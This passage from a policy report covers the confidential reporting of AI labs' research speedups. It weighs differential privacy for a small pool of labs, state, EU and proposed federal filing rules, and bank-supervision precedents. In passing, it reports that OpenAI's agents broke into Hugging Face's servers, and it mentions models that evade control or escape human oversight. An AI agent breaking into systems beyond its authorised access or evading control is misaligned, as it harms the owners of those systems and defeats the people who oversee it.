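No row gives both a usable mean and a meaningful guarantee. A release within about 0.25 of the truth would be accurate enough to follow a trend, but it requires an epsilon of nearly 10, and at that level the limit on what a rival can learn is close to certainty. Getting the same accuracy at an epsilon of 1 would require a pool of 48 labs.

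Narrowing the range to between 1 and 3 would halve the noise, but labs at 3.2 and 6 would both be counted as 3, which would hide the acceleration that the pool exists to detect. Labs could also add noise to their own figures before sending them, so that they needn't trust whoever computes the mean. Each lab's noise would then have to mask a possible difference of 4 instead of 0.8, and even after averaging, the noise would have a standard deviation of 2.5.

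The median is no better, because in the worst case a single lab can move it five times as far as it could move the mean. If the figures are 1, 1, 1, 5 and 5, a lab that switches from 1 to 5 moves the median by the full 4. The noise has to be large enough to hide that change even when the actual figures are 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.2, where no single change could move the median by more than 0.2. If the noise were sized to the actual figures, readers could tell from a large error that the labs were far apart.

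Nissim, Raskhodnikova and Smith, in *Smooth Sensitivity and Sampling in Private Data Analysis*, showed how to fit the noise to the data without this leak, by also allowing for sets of figures that are only a few changes away. This helps when there are hundreds of contributors. With five labs, a few changes are always enough to reach a set where one lab can move the median a lot. If the two fastest labs had reported 5, a third lab changing its figure could move the median from 1.8 to 5, so the noise has to stay large.

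### Protecting a researcher or protecting a lab

The pool needs almost no noise if it surveys staff instead of asking each lab for one number. Suppose 500 researchers at each of the five labs estimate their own speedup, again between 1 and 5. One person can change the mean of the 2,500 answers by at most 0.0016, so at an epsilon of 1 the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.002. The published mean would be accurate to two decimal places, and the pool could truthfully advertise it as differentially private.

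But it would protect the researchers, not the labs. No reader could tell how a particular engineer at the fifth lab answered, but anyone could estimate that lab's average by comparing the mean for four labs with the mean for five. Even with the noise in both releases, the estimate would be within about 0.03 of the true average, 3.2.

The guarantee extends to groups, but epsilon grows in proportion to the size of the group. For 500 colleagues it would be 500, which gives practically no protection. Kotevska and colleagues point out that an institution may contribute so many related records that the group guarantee becomes too weak to be useful, and that people can infer its strategy from aggregate behaviour even if no single record leaks. The pool could treat each lab's 500 answers as one entry, but that would bring back the sensitivity of 0.8 and the noise it requires.

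Labs should therefore ask whose data a differential privacy guarantee protects before they ask how small its epsilon is. In *Guidelines for Evaluating Differential Privacy Guarantees* (Near, Darais and colleagues, 2025), the US standards agency NIST gives the example of a vendor who promises that its software makes it impossible to re-identify any individual in a database. That promise could be true and still be useless to a lab that wants to hide its compute budget.

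### Four releases a year

Each release uses up some privacy, and the epsilons add up. Four quarterly means at an epsilon of 1 each come to 4 for the year, so a rival who could reach 73% certainty after one release could reach 98% after four, because averaging the releases cancels some of the noise. If the true mean stayed at 2.0 all year, the average of the four noisy figures would have a standard deviation of about 0.57, compared with 1.1 for a single figure, and it would keep shrinking with each further release.

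Dwork and colleagues describe epsilon as a "privacy budget" that a series of questions uses up. A pool that limited its total epsilon to 1 per year could use 0.25 each quarter, but the noise would have a standard deviation of 4.5, larger than the 4-point range from 1 to 5.

Letting people ask their own questions of a pool exposes its members' data faster. Dwork and colleagues cite earlier work by Irit Dinur and Nissim on databases that report how many people in any chosen group have some trait. Unless the noise is very large or the number of questions is limited, someone can reconstruct almost the entire database from the answers. An online dashboard that let visitors filter labs by country, size or type of model would create the same risk, so a pool should publish a short, fixed list of results instead.

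### Where AI companies already use it

OpenAI uses differential privacy for Signals, its public data on how people use ChatGPT. Version 1.0 draws on a sample of 100,000 consumer messages a month from July 2024 to December 2025, which software sorts into topics and types of use. OpenAI set a privacy budget (epsilon) of 2 for each message and split it across 24 breakdowns, such as topic by month or age group by topic. By late October, the dataset had reached version 3.0 (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026, *Download data and methodology*).

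One message can appear in at most 21 of the 24 breakdowns, with a weight of up to 1.5. OpenAI adds Gaussian noise, for which sensitivities combine as the square root of the sum of their squares. The total sensitivity is therefore √(21 × 1.5²), or about 6.9, where plain addition would give 31.5. The noise would come to roughly 20 messages in 100,000 even without the further reduction OpenAI makes because it uses only a sample of messages. That barely affects the broad categories, though OpenAI warns that small ones, such as topics by US state, are less precise.

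Gaussian noise needs a second parameter, delta, a small allowance for cases in which the epsilon limit fails. OpenAI sets it at one divided by the number of messages the sampled users sent over the period. That number is tiny for ChatGPT, but a pool of five labs that copied the formula would get a delta of one fifth. A procedure that picked a lab at random and published its exact speedup would meet that standard. Dwork and colleagues used almost the same example in 2006 to show why an average measure of leakage isn't good enough.

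Besides adding noise, OpenAI publishes use per person in each country and US state only as a ranking, rounds shares to three decimal places, and groups rare work activities as "Other". Its privacy guarantee applies to single messages, so it is weaker for someone who sent hundreds.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a system from Google researchers that summarises what people ask chatbots. It groups similar conversations, adds noise to the size of each group, and drops groups that are too small. It then adds noise to keyword counts from the remaining groups, and a language model writes each summary from the keywords without seeing the conversations. Each noisy stage has its own epsilon, and the total is their sum. Anthropic's comparable tool, Clio, strips out personal details and publishes only large groups, but it has no formal privacy guarantee.

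A similar system could turn thousands of reports of AI misbehaviour from several labs into a list of common problems, without repeating any lab's account. It would hide individual incidents but would not prevent readers from identifying labs. If a summary described problems with a type of agent that only one lab was known to use, readers would know which lab had them.

There are enough ChatGPT users and chatbot conversations that added noise barely changes the total. Sometimes there are also enough companies to hide each one in a broad group. OpenAI's *Enterprise signals* compares the tenth of business customers that use AI most with the middle tenth, and reports that output per active user is 8.3 times as high in the top group, up from 2.6 times in January. Each tenth contains many customers, so the comparison doesn't expose any one of them, but five labs are too few to group this way.

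### Rounding, bands, medians, delay and counts

Adding noise doesn't work for five labs, so a pool that small has to publish less detail. The table shows several ways to do this, using speedups of 1.4, 1.6, 1.8, 2.0 and 3.2. The third column gives the worst case, in which a rival already knows the first four speedups.

| What the pool publishes | Result | What the rival learns about the fifth lab | What readers lose |
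|---|---|---|---|
| Exact mean | 2.0 | 3.2 | How far apart the labs are |
| Mean to the nearest 0.5 | 2.0 | Between 1.95 and 4.45 | Gradual change |
| Median | 1.8 | At least 1.8 | Any sign of a runaway leader |
| Labs in each band (under 1.5, 1.5 to 2, 2 to 3, 3 or more) | 1, 2, 1, 1 | At least 3 | Exact levels |
| Exact mean, two years late | 2.0 | 3.2, two years late | Early warning |
| Number of labs above 2 | 1 | Above 2 | How far above |

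Rounding is easy to explain and protects fairly well, but it can mislead. If means are rounded to the nearest 0.5, a rise from 1.76 to 2.24 doesn't show, while a further rise of 0.02 appears as a jump from 2.0 to 2.5. The protection is also uneven, because a rival learns most when a result is close to a rounding boundary and adding one lab's data changes the rounded figure.

Bands show how spread out the labs are, which an average hides, but with five labs, most bands contain one lab or none. In the example, every lab learns that exactly one has reached 3, and most people in the industry would have a good idea which one. If the pool followed statisticians' usual minimum of three labs per band, it would have to withhold all four bands.

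The median hides the fastest lab's speedup best, since it would be 1.8 whether that speedup was 2.1 or 10. But outsiders mainly want to know about the fastest lab, because recursive self-improvement would show up there first. With an odd number of labs, the median is also one lab's exact figure. Nobody else can tell whose it is without more information, but the lab in the middle learns that two rivals are at or above its speedup and two are at or below it.

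Delay relies on secrets losing their value, which they do at different speeds, because rivals can still do the subtraction once the figures are out. Once a lab has released a model, rivals gain little from knowing when its training began, so a year's delay would make old compute shares fairly harmless. The same delay would make a speedup figure nearly useless as a warning, given how quickly Claude's share of Anthropic's research grew during 2026. A pool could publish one result promptly with little detail and the full averages a year or two later.

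For prompt results on research speedups, the best choice for five labs is probably to publish how many of them are above a threshold. Each release reveals at most one yes-or-no fact about each lab, and one lab's false report changes the count by no more than one. The threshold can also be one that matters in practice, such as the doubling of research speed that triggers extra safeguards under Anthropic's policy. Adding Laplace noise would make the count too inaccurate to be useful, since at an epsilon of 1 the rounded number would be right only 39% of the time.

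The pool has to choose its thresholds before it sees any figures, and keep them. If it asked how many labs were above 2 in one quarter, then 2.5, 3 and 3.5 in the next three, the answers in the example would be 1, 1, 1 and 0, and readers would know that the leader was between 3 and 3.5. A count also reveals more at the extremes. If the count is zero or five, everyone learns which side of the threshold every lab is on. If it is four, the lab below the threshold learns that all its rivals are above it.

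The first lab to pass is the hardest to hide, because the count goes from 0 to 1 when people are already guessing who is ahead. The pool could publish only "none", "at least one" or "most". "At least one" would still warn the public without revealing whether any other lab had passed. The pool could also wait until three labs had passed, but by then the warning might be a year late.

A threshold also gives labs near it a stronger reason to misreport their figures slightly. Reporting 1.97 instead of 2.03 changes a count of labs above 2, but it shifts a mean of five labs by only about 0.01, which nobody would notice. Labs should therefore submit the figure itself, with a sealed copy of the records behind it, and let the intermediary or the protocol make the comparison. Auditors choosing whose records to open should start with the labs just below the threshold.

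## Confidential filing with a regulator

A regulator can require every lab to report, whereas a voluntary pool can inspect the records only of labs that agree. A regulator can also check the records behind a figure and seek a fine if the lab lied, while the law keeps the report from rivals. Companies have long reported to tax authorities this way. A filing law must specify who files and how often, what the filing contains, which officials may read it, what they may publish, and what else the government may do with it. Three American states and the European Union have written such rules for frontier labs, but none requires a lab to report its research speedup.

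### What three states require

California's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies in full to a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Every three months, the company must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from using its own models internally. It can choose another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

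Catastrophic risk is defined narrowly here, as a material risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades control. The definition doesn't include faster research, so a lab whose research had become ten times faster would need to mention it only if its own assessment found that the speed could lead to such an incident. The lab writes both the assessment and the summary, so it could omit the figure at either stage.

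The New York State Senate's *S. 8828* (2026) rewrote the state's RAISE Act to follow the Californian model. From 1 January 2027, labs must send the same quarterly summaries to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers. Labs can use a different schedule only if the office agrees. The office may also pass the summaries to other government bodies, whereas California allows this only for incident reports and reports from employees. Californian officials must "strongly consider" the risk to trade secrets before they pass anything on, while New York officials may do so but don't have to.

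*NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a guide from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, notes that New York's office can write its own rules, while California's law gives no agency such broad power. The New York text specifically lets the office consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency. The office could therefore probably add research speedup to the quarterly filing without a new law.

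Illinois was the third state to legislate. Its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026, and the law takes effect in January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the summaries go to the state's emergency management agency. From 2028, each large lab must also hire an independent auditor every year. The auditor can see everything reasonably necessary for the audit, but the lab may require the work to be done on its premises and restrict note-taking. State officials get only a redacted copy of the audit report, so a private auditor will often know more about a lab than the state does. The New York State Senate's *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in May, would require similar yearly checks, including whether a lab's statements to the state match the verifier's findings,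 and would let officials inspect the unredacted report.

The fines are small for companies of this size. California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York's can seek $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. If California caught one false summary in ten, the expected fine for each would be at most $100,000, or 0.02% of the revenue threshold at which the law applies. Both states excuse statements about risk that were reasonable and made in good faith, an exception that would cover most disputes over how to measure a speedup.

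### What the European Union requires

In the EU, a company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI must give the European Commission's AI Office a report on each model's risks and safeguards before putting the model on the market, according to *The EU's General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, a summary by the law firm BCLP. It must also report serious incidents, within two days if a model has irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure.

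The safety chapter (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* treats a model's ability to automate AI research as one possible source of risk. A lab might therefore test that ability and report the score, but it doesn't have to report how much faster its own research has become. A report due at release can also come months after the lab's researchers started using the model.

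The Commission's power to request information began on 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), so it could also ask a lab for its speedup directly. *Article 78* of the EU AI Act requires officials to protect trade secrets and confidential business information, including source code. They may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only under a provision of the Act that requires a confidentiality agreement with the country concerned.

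Article 78 may protect companies too much. A critique on Oxford Law Blogs (2025) objects that regulators must show that the information they request is "strictly necessary", a term the Act leaves undefined, while a company can often block access by asserting that something is secret. The problem is greatest for figures that no rule mentions. A lab could argue that the Commission doesn't need to know its research speedup to judge whether a particular model is safe, and the argument would be hard to dismiss.

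| | California | New York | Illinois | European Union |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the filing | Office of Emergency Services | Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency | The Commission's AI Office |
| Regular filing | Quarterly summary of risk from internal use | The same | The same | Report on each model before release |
| Sharing with other governments or agencies | Incident and employee reports only | Summaries too, at the office's discretion | Incident reports, but not summaries | Foreign regulators, under a confidentiality agreement |
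| What the state publishes or reports each year | Anonymised incidents, from 2027 | Anonymised incidents and anything else relevant to safety, from 2028 | The same as New York, from 2029 | No equivalent yearly report in the code |
| Requires research speedup | No | No | No | No |

### A filing designed for research automation

The fullest design for collecting these figures is in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a 2026 blueprint for federal law by the Washington advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The group wants a separate reporting programme for AI research automation because faster research could increase every other danger and advance faster than the rules meant to contain it. It also argues that human oversight shrinks as automation grows, so time to set up reporting is running out, and that the government can't see the evidence inside companies that would show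 whether automation compounds or stalls.

The programme would cover companies that have trained or started to train a model with at least 10²⁶ operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. A startup that spent $2 billion on training and sold nothing would have to file under the blueprint, but would be exempt from the states' quarterly requirement because it has no revenue.

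1. Each quarter, the lab reports the share of its compute that went to AI working autonomously in each of four categories of research and development. It can add its own estimates, such as how many hours of researchers' work the AI did.
2. The lab also reports how closely people supervise that work, including the share of AI outputs that a person examined.
3. If automation changes materially between quarterly filings, the lab reports the change within four business days of discovering it.
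4. The regulator can examine the lab, or send an accredited outside verifier to inspect its internal records.
5. The regulator publishes an annual report with figures combined across the labs. Separate public summaries cover only safety, evaluation and oversight, which the group considers less commercially sensitive.

The timetable comes from the rules of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which require listed American companies to file quarterly results and to report major events within four business days. Under the blueprint, a lab would face penalties for knowingly false statements and for failing to keep records, but not for correcting an honest mistake or a truthful disclosure alone. The scheme would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

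The group was right to make estimates of saved labour only a supplement. METR's trials showed that staff are poor judges of their own speed, while a regulator can check compute shares against the logs that labs already keep. The regulator could also use the review figures to see whether human oversight is keeping up, which a speedup might hide. Suppose a lab's agents produce 10,000 pieces of work in a quarter and people check 200 of them, or 2%. If the agents produce 40,000 the next quarter and people still check only 200, the share falls to 0.5%. The regulator would see that drop even if nobody could say how much faster the research was going.

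Compute shares don't measure the speed of research, so a regulator would have to estimate any speedup from the filings and other evidence. The blueprint also collects the division of compute, which Chan and colleagues rated the most sensitive metric. Because it does so in more detail than any lab has published, it is defensible only if the filings stay secret.

The four-day rule is for sudden jumps, such as when a lab gives its researchers a much better model. Gradual growth would show up in the quarterly filings. If the share of compute that agents use autonomously rose by a tenth every month, it would triple in a year, and each filing would show a rise of about a third. Without a numerical trigger for a material change, such as a doubling of that share since the last filing, each lab would decide for itself what counted as a jump. The blueprint leaves such details to the regulator's rules.

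In *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI*, DiMolfetta (2026) reported on the group's framework in October, while a task force under Jay Clayton was shaping the government's relationship with AI developers. Clayton chaired the SEC from 2017 to 2020, so he knows the filing system the group used as its model.

### Bills in Congress

By early December 2026, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals to regulate frontier AI, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), by the news site Transformer. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place.

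Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a lab released an advanced model. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside the companies and let the government require limits on how fast AI capabilities grow. To enforce such a limit, officials would need an agreed measure of that growth, and every lab would have a strong reason to make its progress look slow.

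Other proposals have overlapped with these. *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes a June bill that would require developers to report their models' dangerous capabilities. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* on a Senate draft that would override state AI laws. Depending on its wording, the draft could end the quarterly summaries before New York and Illinois had received any. Davis Wright Tremaine also expects the two states' laws to be prime targets of an existing presidential order that tells federal agencies to challenge state AI laws.

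### Records requests and hackers

Anyone can ask an American public body for its records, so a promise of secrecy needs an exemption that holds up in court. The three states wrote exemptions into their AI laws, but New York's cites the wrong section. It covers assessments of risk from internal use that labs submit under section 1421 of the state's business law, while the duty to send quarterly summaries is in section 1422. A court would probably treat the summaries as exempt anyway, particularly if they contained trade secrets, but the legislature could easily remove the doubt by correcting the reference.

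The federal Freedom of Information Act has a general exemption for trade secrets and confidential commercial information. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in a 2019 case over a South Dakota newspaper's request for data on how much individual shops took in food stamps. The court ruled that the government does not have to show that release would cause substantial competitive harm, and can withhold information that a business normally keeps private, at least if officials promised to protect it. The exemption would cover most of what labs would file under the blueprint, though a lab could hardly claim that a research speedup it had published in a blog post was secret.

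Congress could give labs firmer protection by exempting these filings from the Freedom of Information Act in the new law. A judge would then only have to decide whether a document was one of the filings, rather than weigh each figure in it. Since 2009, any new exemption of this kind has had to cite the relevant paragraph of the Act to be valid. A separate law already makes it a crime, punishable by up to a year in prison, for federal employees to disclose companies' trade secrets without authorisation.

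Confidentiality rules do not stop hackers from stealing filings. In 2016, hackers broke into the SEC's filing system and stole earnings reports that companies had submitted but not yet published. Traders used them to make more than $4 million before the reports were public. The SEC disclosed the breach in 2017. A lab's quarterly compute figures would be worth far more to a rival or a foreign government, and they would stay valuable for longer because, unlike earnings reports, they would remain secret long after filing.

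The risk of a breach grows with the number of regulators that hold a lab's figures. If a lab gave the same figure to three states, the European Commission and a federal regulator, six organisations would hold it, including the lab. If each had an independent 2% chance of a serious breach every year, the yearly risk of at least one breach would be about 11%, compared with 2% if only the lab held the figure. New York's power to pass summaries to other agencies would increase the risk further. Governments could reduce it by letting one regulator hold the figures while the others read them on its premises, or by requiring each regulator to delete the raw figures on a fixed schedule.

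### The government's other roles

A federal filing would go to a government that also buys from the labs, fights them in court and investigates them. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic began when the company wanted assurances that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The government refused and designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. In September a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. The majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. A federal court in California had earlier ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation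 for Anthropic's speech.

A quarterly filing would show how much of Anthropic's research Claude does without supervision. The Pentagon's lawyers could use that figure to argue that the company doesn't fully control its products, which could give Anthropic a reason to understate it.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair and deceptive business practices, creates a similar problem. It has subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible consumer protection violations and has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026). Suppose a lab tells the public that its research speedup is below 2 and tells a safety regulator that it might be above. An investigator who saw both statements could call the public one deceptive. A cautious lawyer would more likely respond to that risk by making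 the private filing as vague as the public statement than by making the public statement more honest. *Senators move to force AI companies to disclose more* (Gold, 2026) reported in September on a Senate measure that would have the FTC enforce disclosure rules for AI companies, which would put the same agency in charge of the disclosures and the investigation.

Labs also don't know what the White House would do with a high number. Executive Order 14409, from 2 June 2026, led to a voluntary framework that gives the federal government access to frontier models before their wider release. The administration has not published the framework. In its blueprint, Americans for Responsible Innovation claims that the administration regularly prevents model releases "based on unspecified criteria". A lab that doesn't know the criteria has to assume that reporting rapid automation could delay its next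 product, which encourages it to understate its figures.

An independent regulator could offer some reassurance. The blueprint would leave the technical work to the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which tests AI models for the government. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, and according to the Associated Press, officials there had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. PBS News ran the story (*Staff at U.S. center for AI safety*, 2026) under a headline that said the arrangement raised concerns about independence. An informal reporting line is particularly bad for confidential data, because a rule about who may read a file doesn't stop an official from describing its contents to someone else.

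Congress has previously limited how agencies can use data they collect from companies. In the early 1990s the Justice Department concluded that the Energy Information Administration, which collects figures from energy companies for official statistics, had to hand over individual companies' data for law enforcement. A 2002 law let agencies collect data under a pledge to use it only for statistics. Officials who wilfully break the pledge face up to five years in prison.

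A pledge that strict wouldn't suit AI safety. If a filing showed that a lab had lost control of its research agents, the regulator would need to act on it, and under the blueprint filings can lead to inspections and stricter rules. A narrower restriction could let the safety regulator use the filings to prevent listed dangers, while barring the Pentagon's buyers and the FTC from obtaining them without a court order. The blueprint's promise that no lab will face a penalty for truthful disclosure alone would also have to bind other agencies, because it would protect labs much less if those agencies were free to use the data.

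### What Congress and the public would see

Secret filing can leave everyone outside the executive branch uninformed. In September 2026 a coalition including Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and Consumer Reports wrote to Senate leaders that neither the public nor lawmakers had meaningful insight into what the most advanced models can do. A week earlier, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other organisations had asked President Trump to publish the framework behind the June order. They accepted that some parts might need to stay secret, but insisted that the government disclose its standards and how the process worked. They also warned that sharing the rules only with the largest companies could entrench those companies.

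The group's support for confidential filings is consistent with this complaint. A lab's compute shares can stay secret while the form, the definitions, the thresholds and the list of agencies with access are public. Outsiders could then judge whether the regulator was asking the right questions without seeing the answers. Some people want labs to publish the figures themselves, which raises the question of how rivals would react.

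Congress can get more than the public reports. The Freedom of Information Act's exemptions don't allow agencies to withhold records from Congress, and congressional committees can issue subpoenas. The law could prevent disputes over access by naming the committees that may read the filings in a secure room, as the intelligence committees read classified material. State legislators have less access. California's law lets officials send incident reports to the legislature but has no such provision for the quarterly summaries.

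Regulators usually inform the public through aggregate reports. California's first is due from January 2027, but it will cover only critical safety incidents, which may be so few that readers could identify a company even if the report leaves out its name. For example, readers would recognise an anonymous account of a break-in like the one the press reported, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's servers.

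The blueprint's annual report would cover research automation itself, but annual reporting is slow for this field. A report covering 2025 would not have shown how quickly Claude took over parts of Anthropic's research in 2026, and one covering 2026 might not appear until spring 2027. If a regulator or a voluntary pool published a total for a handful of companies, each company could also subtract its own figure to get the combined figure for the others.

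A regulator could publish a count every quarter, such as how many labs had passed a fixed level of automation, and keep the detailed figures for the annual report. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, could check the counts against the filings, so readers wouldn't have to trust a regulator under pressure from the White House. The count would also be more complete than one from a voluntary pool. New York will publish a list of the large labs registered with its office. With a similar federal list, readers would know how many labs the count should include, and no lab could drop out unnoticed.

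## How bank supervisors handle confidential data

American bank supervisors have combined public and secret reporting since the 1860s, so they offer a long record of how confidential filing works. Three federal agencies share the work. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) supervises national banks, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) insures deposits and supervises many state banks, and the Federal Reserve (the Fed) supervises other state banks and the companies that own banks. Together they oversee more than 4,000 banks and know far more about each one than they publish.

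### From public accounts to secret grades

Every insured bank files a public Call Report each quarter, listing its loans, deposits, losses and profits under standard headings and accounting rules. The name goes back to 1869, when Congress let the Comptroller of the Currency call for a bank's figures as of a past date, because banks had been tidying up their books for reporting dates they knew in advance. A regulator could also choose past dates when asking AI labs how they use their computing power. If a lab cut its agents' share of computing only in the last week of each quarter, a figure for the last day would miss what happened in the other twelve weeks, while a day picked at random after the quarter ended would fall in those weeks 92% of the time.

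The agencies use the Call Reports to produce the Uniform Bank Performance Report, which is also public and compares each bank's ratios with the average for similar banks. The averages leave out the top and bottom 5%, so one extreme bank can't distort them.

Companies with at least $100 billion in assets also send the Fed two confidential reports. Form FR Y-14 covers individual loans and supplies data for the stress tests, in which the Fed estimates how much each company would lose in a severe recession. Form FR 2052a shows how much cash a company expects to receive and pay out, and when. If depositors saw a shortfall in this report, they might rush to withdraw their money.

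Supervisors also grade every bank from 1 (best) to 5 on its capital, assets, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk, a system called CAMELS after the initials. Directors and senior managers learn the grades but may not reveal them.

| Information | Which banks | How often | Who sees it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call Report | All insured banks | Quarterly | Everyone |
| Uniform Bank Performance Report | All insured banks | Quarterly | Everyone |
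| FR Y-14 | Companies with $100 billion or more | Monthly, quarterly and yearly parts | Supervisors |
| FR 2052a | Companies with $100 billion or more | Every business day for the largest, monthly for others | Supervisors |
| CAMELS grades | All insured banks | After full examinations, usually every 12 or 18 months | Supervisors and the bank's leaders |

The Fed publishes summaries of the ratings it gives large companies. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed, up sharply from 2024. But under the revised system a company with one weak mark out of three can still count as well managed, so the rise doesn't show that management improved. CAMELS may change too. According to FindKnowDo's *FRB Highlights Broad Reforms to Bank Oversight*, Michelle Bowman, the Fed's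 vice chair for supervision, wants CAMELS, which has hardly changed since 1979, to use more objective measures.

### Who owns a supervisor's findings

Examination reports, grades and letters between a bank and its examiners are called confidential supervisory information. Under the OCC's current rules they belong to the OCC, including copies in the bank's own files. A bank may show them to its staff, lawyers and auditors but needs permission to show them to almost anyone else. The rules also state that unauthorised disclosure may count as theft of government property, a federal crime that carries up to ten years in prison.

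The OCC (2026) gives two reasons for keeping supervisory information secret. Bad news could drive away customers and start a run on the bank. Examiners would also soften their criticism, and banks would share less, if they expected outsiders to see this information. Only the second reason applies to labs, because they don't hold deposits.

The OCC nevertheless thinks its rules put too much weight on secrecy, and in August 2026 it proposed loosening them. The FDIC had proposed similar changes in June. Simpson Thacher's *FDIC and OCC Propose New Frameworks for Disclosure of Confidential Supervisory Information* (2026) compares the two. Both would let banks show the information to contractors, candidates for top jobs and possible merger partners without asking first. The OCC would also let banks give it to a nonprofit for pooling, on these conditions:

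- The nonprofit combines anonymised information from several banks, either to publish the result or, if it is a trade association, to argue its members' case.
- A written agreement describes one specific collection, lasting no more than three months.
- The nonprofit limits access to staff who need the information, and returns or destroys it afterwards.
- The OCC can sue to enforce the confidentiality agreement, although the bank and the nonprofit are the ones who sign it.

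The OCC excludes commercial firms because they might use the data for their own profit. A law on AI filings could copy this provision almost word for word. A nonprofit evaluator could then pool figures that labs had already prepared for the regulator, and the regulator could punish misuse.

The proposal also lets a bank share documents it wrote for itself, such as a business plan, even though the copies it sends to the OCC are confidential. Without a similar clause, a lab that had filed its research speedup figure with a regulator might need permission to publish it.

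Under the OCC's proposal, anyone could request most of its records once they were 25 years old, by which time the agency expects them to be of little use to competitors. The OCC would also delete its warning about prosecution, which it thinks discourages lawful sharing. The legal basis for that warning weakened in 2022, when a federal appeals court ruled that a Medicare agency's confidential plans for payment rates were not government property in the sense the warning relies on. Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information* notes that the FDIC would keep its own references to prosecution and that the Fed's rules would still differ from both.

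### Leaks and break-ins

In 2014 Rohit Bansal left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York for Goldman Sachs, which was advising a bank he used to examine. A former colleague at the Fed sent him confidential documents, and Bansal shared some of the information inside Goldman. The firm reported the leak and fired him. Both men pleaded guilty to a misdemeanour and received probation. Goldman paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Fed in 2016, which together came to about one day of its revenue. The Fed imposed its penalty after finding that Goldman's staff had been using confidential supervisory information to win business since at least 2012.

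AI labs would probably face the same problem, because few people understand frontier AI well enough to examine it and the labs want to hire those who do. American law makes senior bank examiners wait a year before working for a bank they examined. An equivalent rule for AI would have to cover investors, cloud providers and advisers as well as the labs, since Bansal went to work for an adviser.

In April 2025 the OCC told Congress that hackers had read staff emails containing sensitive information about banks' finances, and some of the largest banks then cut back on sending the OCC files electronically. In a fuller response in July 2026, the agencies said they would transfer and store less of the most sensitive data and review more of it on banks' premises, according to *Regulators tighten handling of sensitive exam data* (Sanneh, 2026). They also promised to tell banks about a material breach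 within 72 hours. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) points out that a binding rule gives banks only 36 hours to report their own serious breaches, while nobody can enforce the regulators' promise. In September the Fed's inspector general still found weaknesses in how the Fed identifies and resolves security incidents, according to *Fed watchdog flags gaps in security incident oversight* (Volkova, 2026). Labs could reasonably ask Congress to put the regulator's security duties in the same law as the labs' duty to file.

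### When supervisors publish names

In early 2009 investors didn't know which big American banks could survive the financial crisis. The Fed tested the 19 largest and on 7 May published the results for each one by name, a sharp break with its usual secrecy. Ten needed a total of about $75 billion in extra capital, and most raised it from private investors within months. In *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity* (2010), Stavros Peristiani, Donald Morgan and Vanessa Savino of the New York Fed found that investors had mostly guessed which banks were short of capital but not by how much. After the results came out, share prices moved according to how far each bank's shortfall differed from what investors had expected.

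European supervisors tried the same thing in 2010 with a softer test. Only seven of 91 banks failed, with a combined shortfall of €3.5 billion. Ireland's two largest banks passed, and by November the Irish government needed an international rescue, largely because of its banks. In the American test, the US Treasury had also promised to supply any capital that investors wouldn't, so a bad result came with a remedy. Nobody has an equivalent remedy for a lab whose research is going dangerously fast. Publishing its name and speedup would alarm people without telling them what happens next, unless the law already required a response to that figure, such as extra safeguards.

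Publicly identifying banks that get help can also discourage banks from seeking it. The Fed lends to banks that are short of cash through its discount window, but banks avoid it because borrowing there looks like a sign of trouble. Olivier Armantier and colleagues estimated in *Discount Window Stigma During the 2007–2008 Financial Crisis* (2015) that banks paid about 0.44 percentage points more to borrow elsewhere, and about 1.26 points more after Lehman Brothers collapsed.

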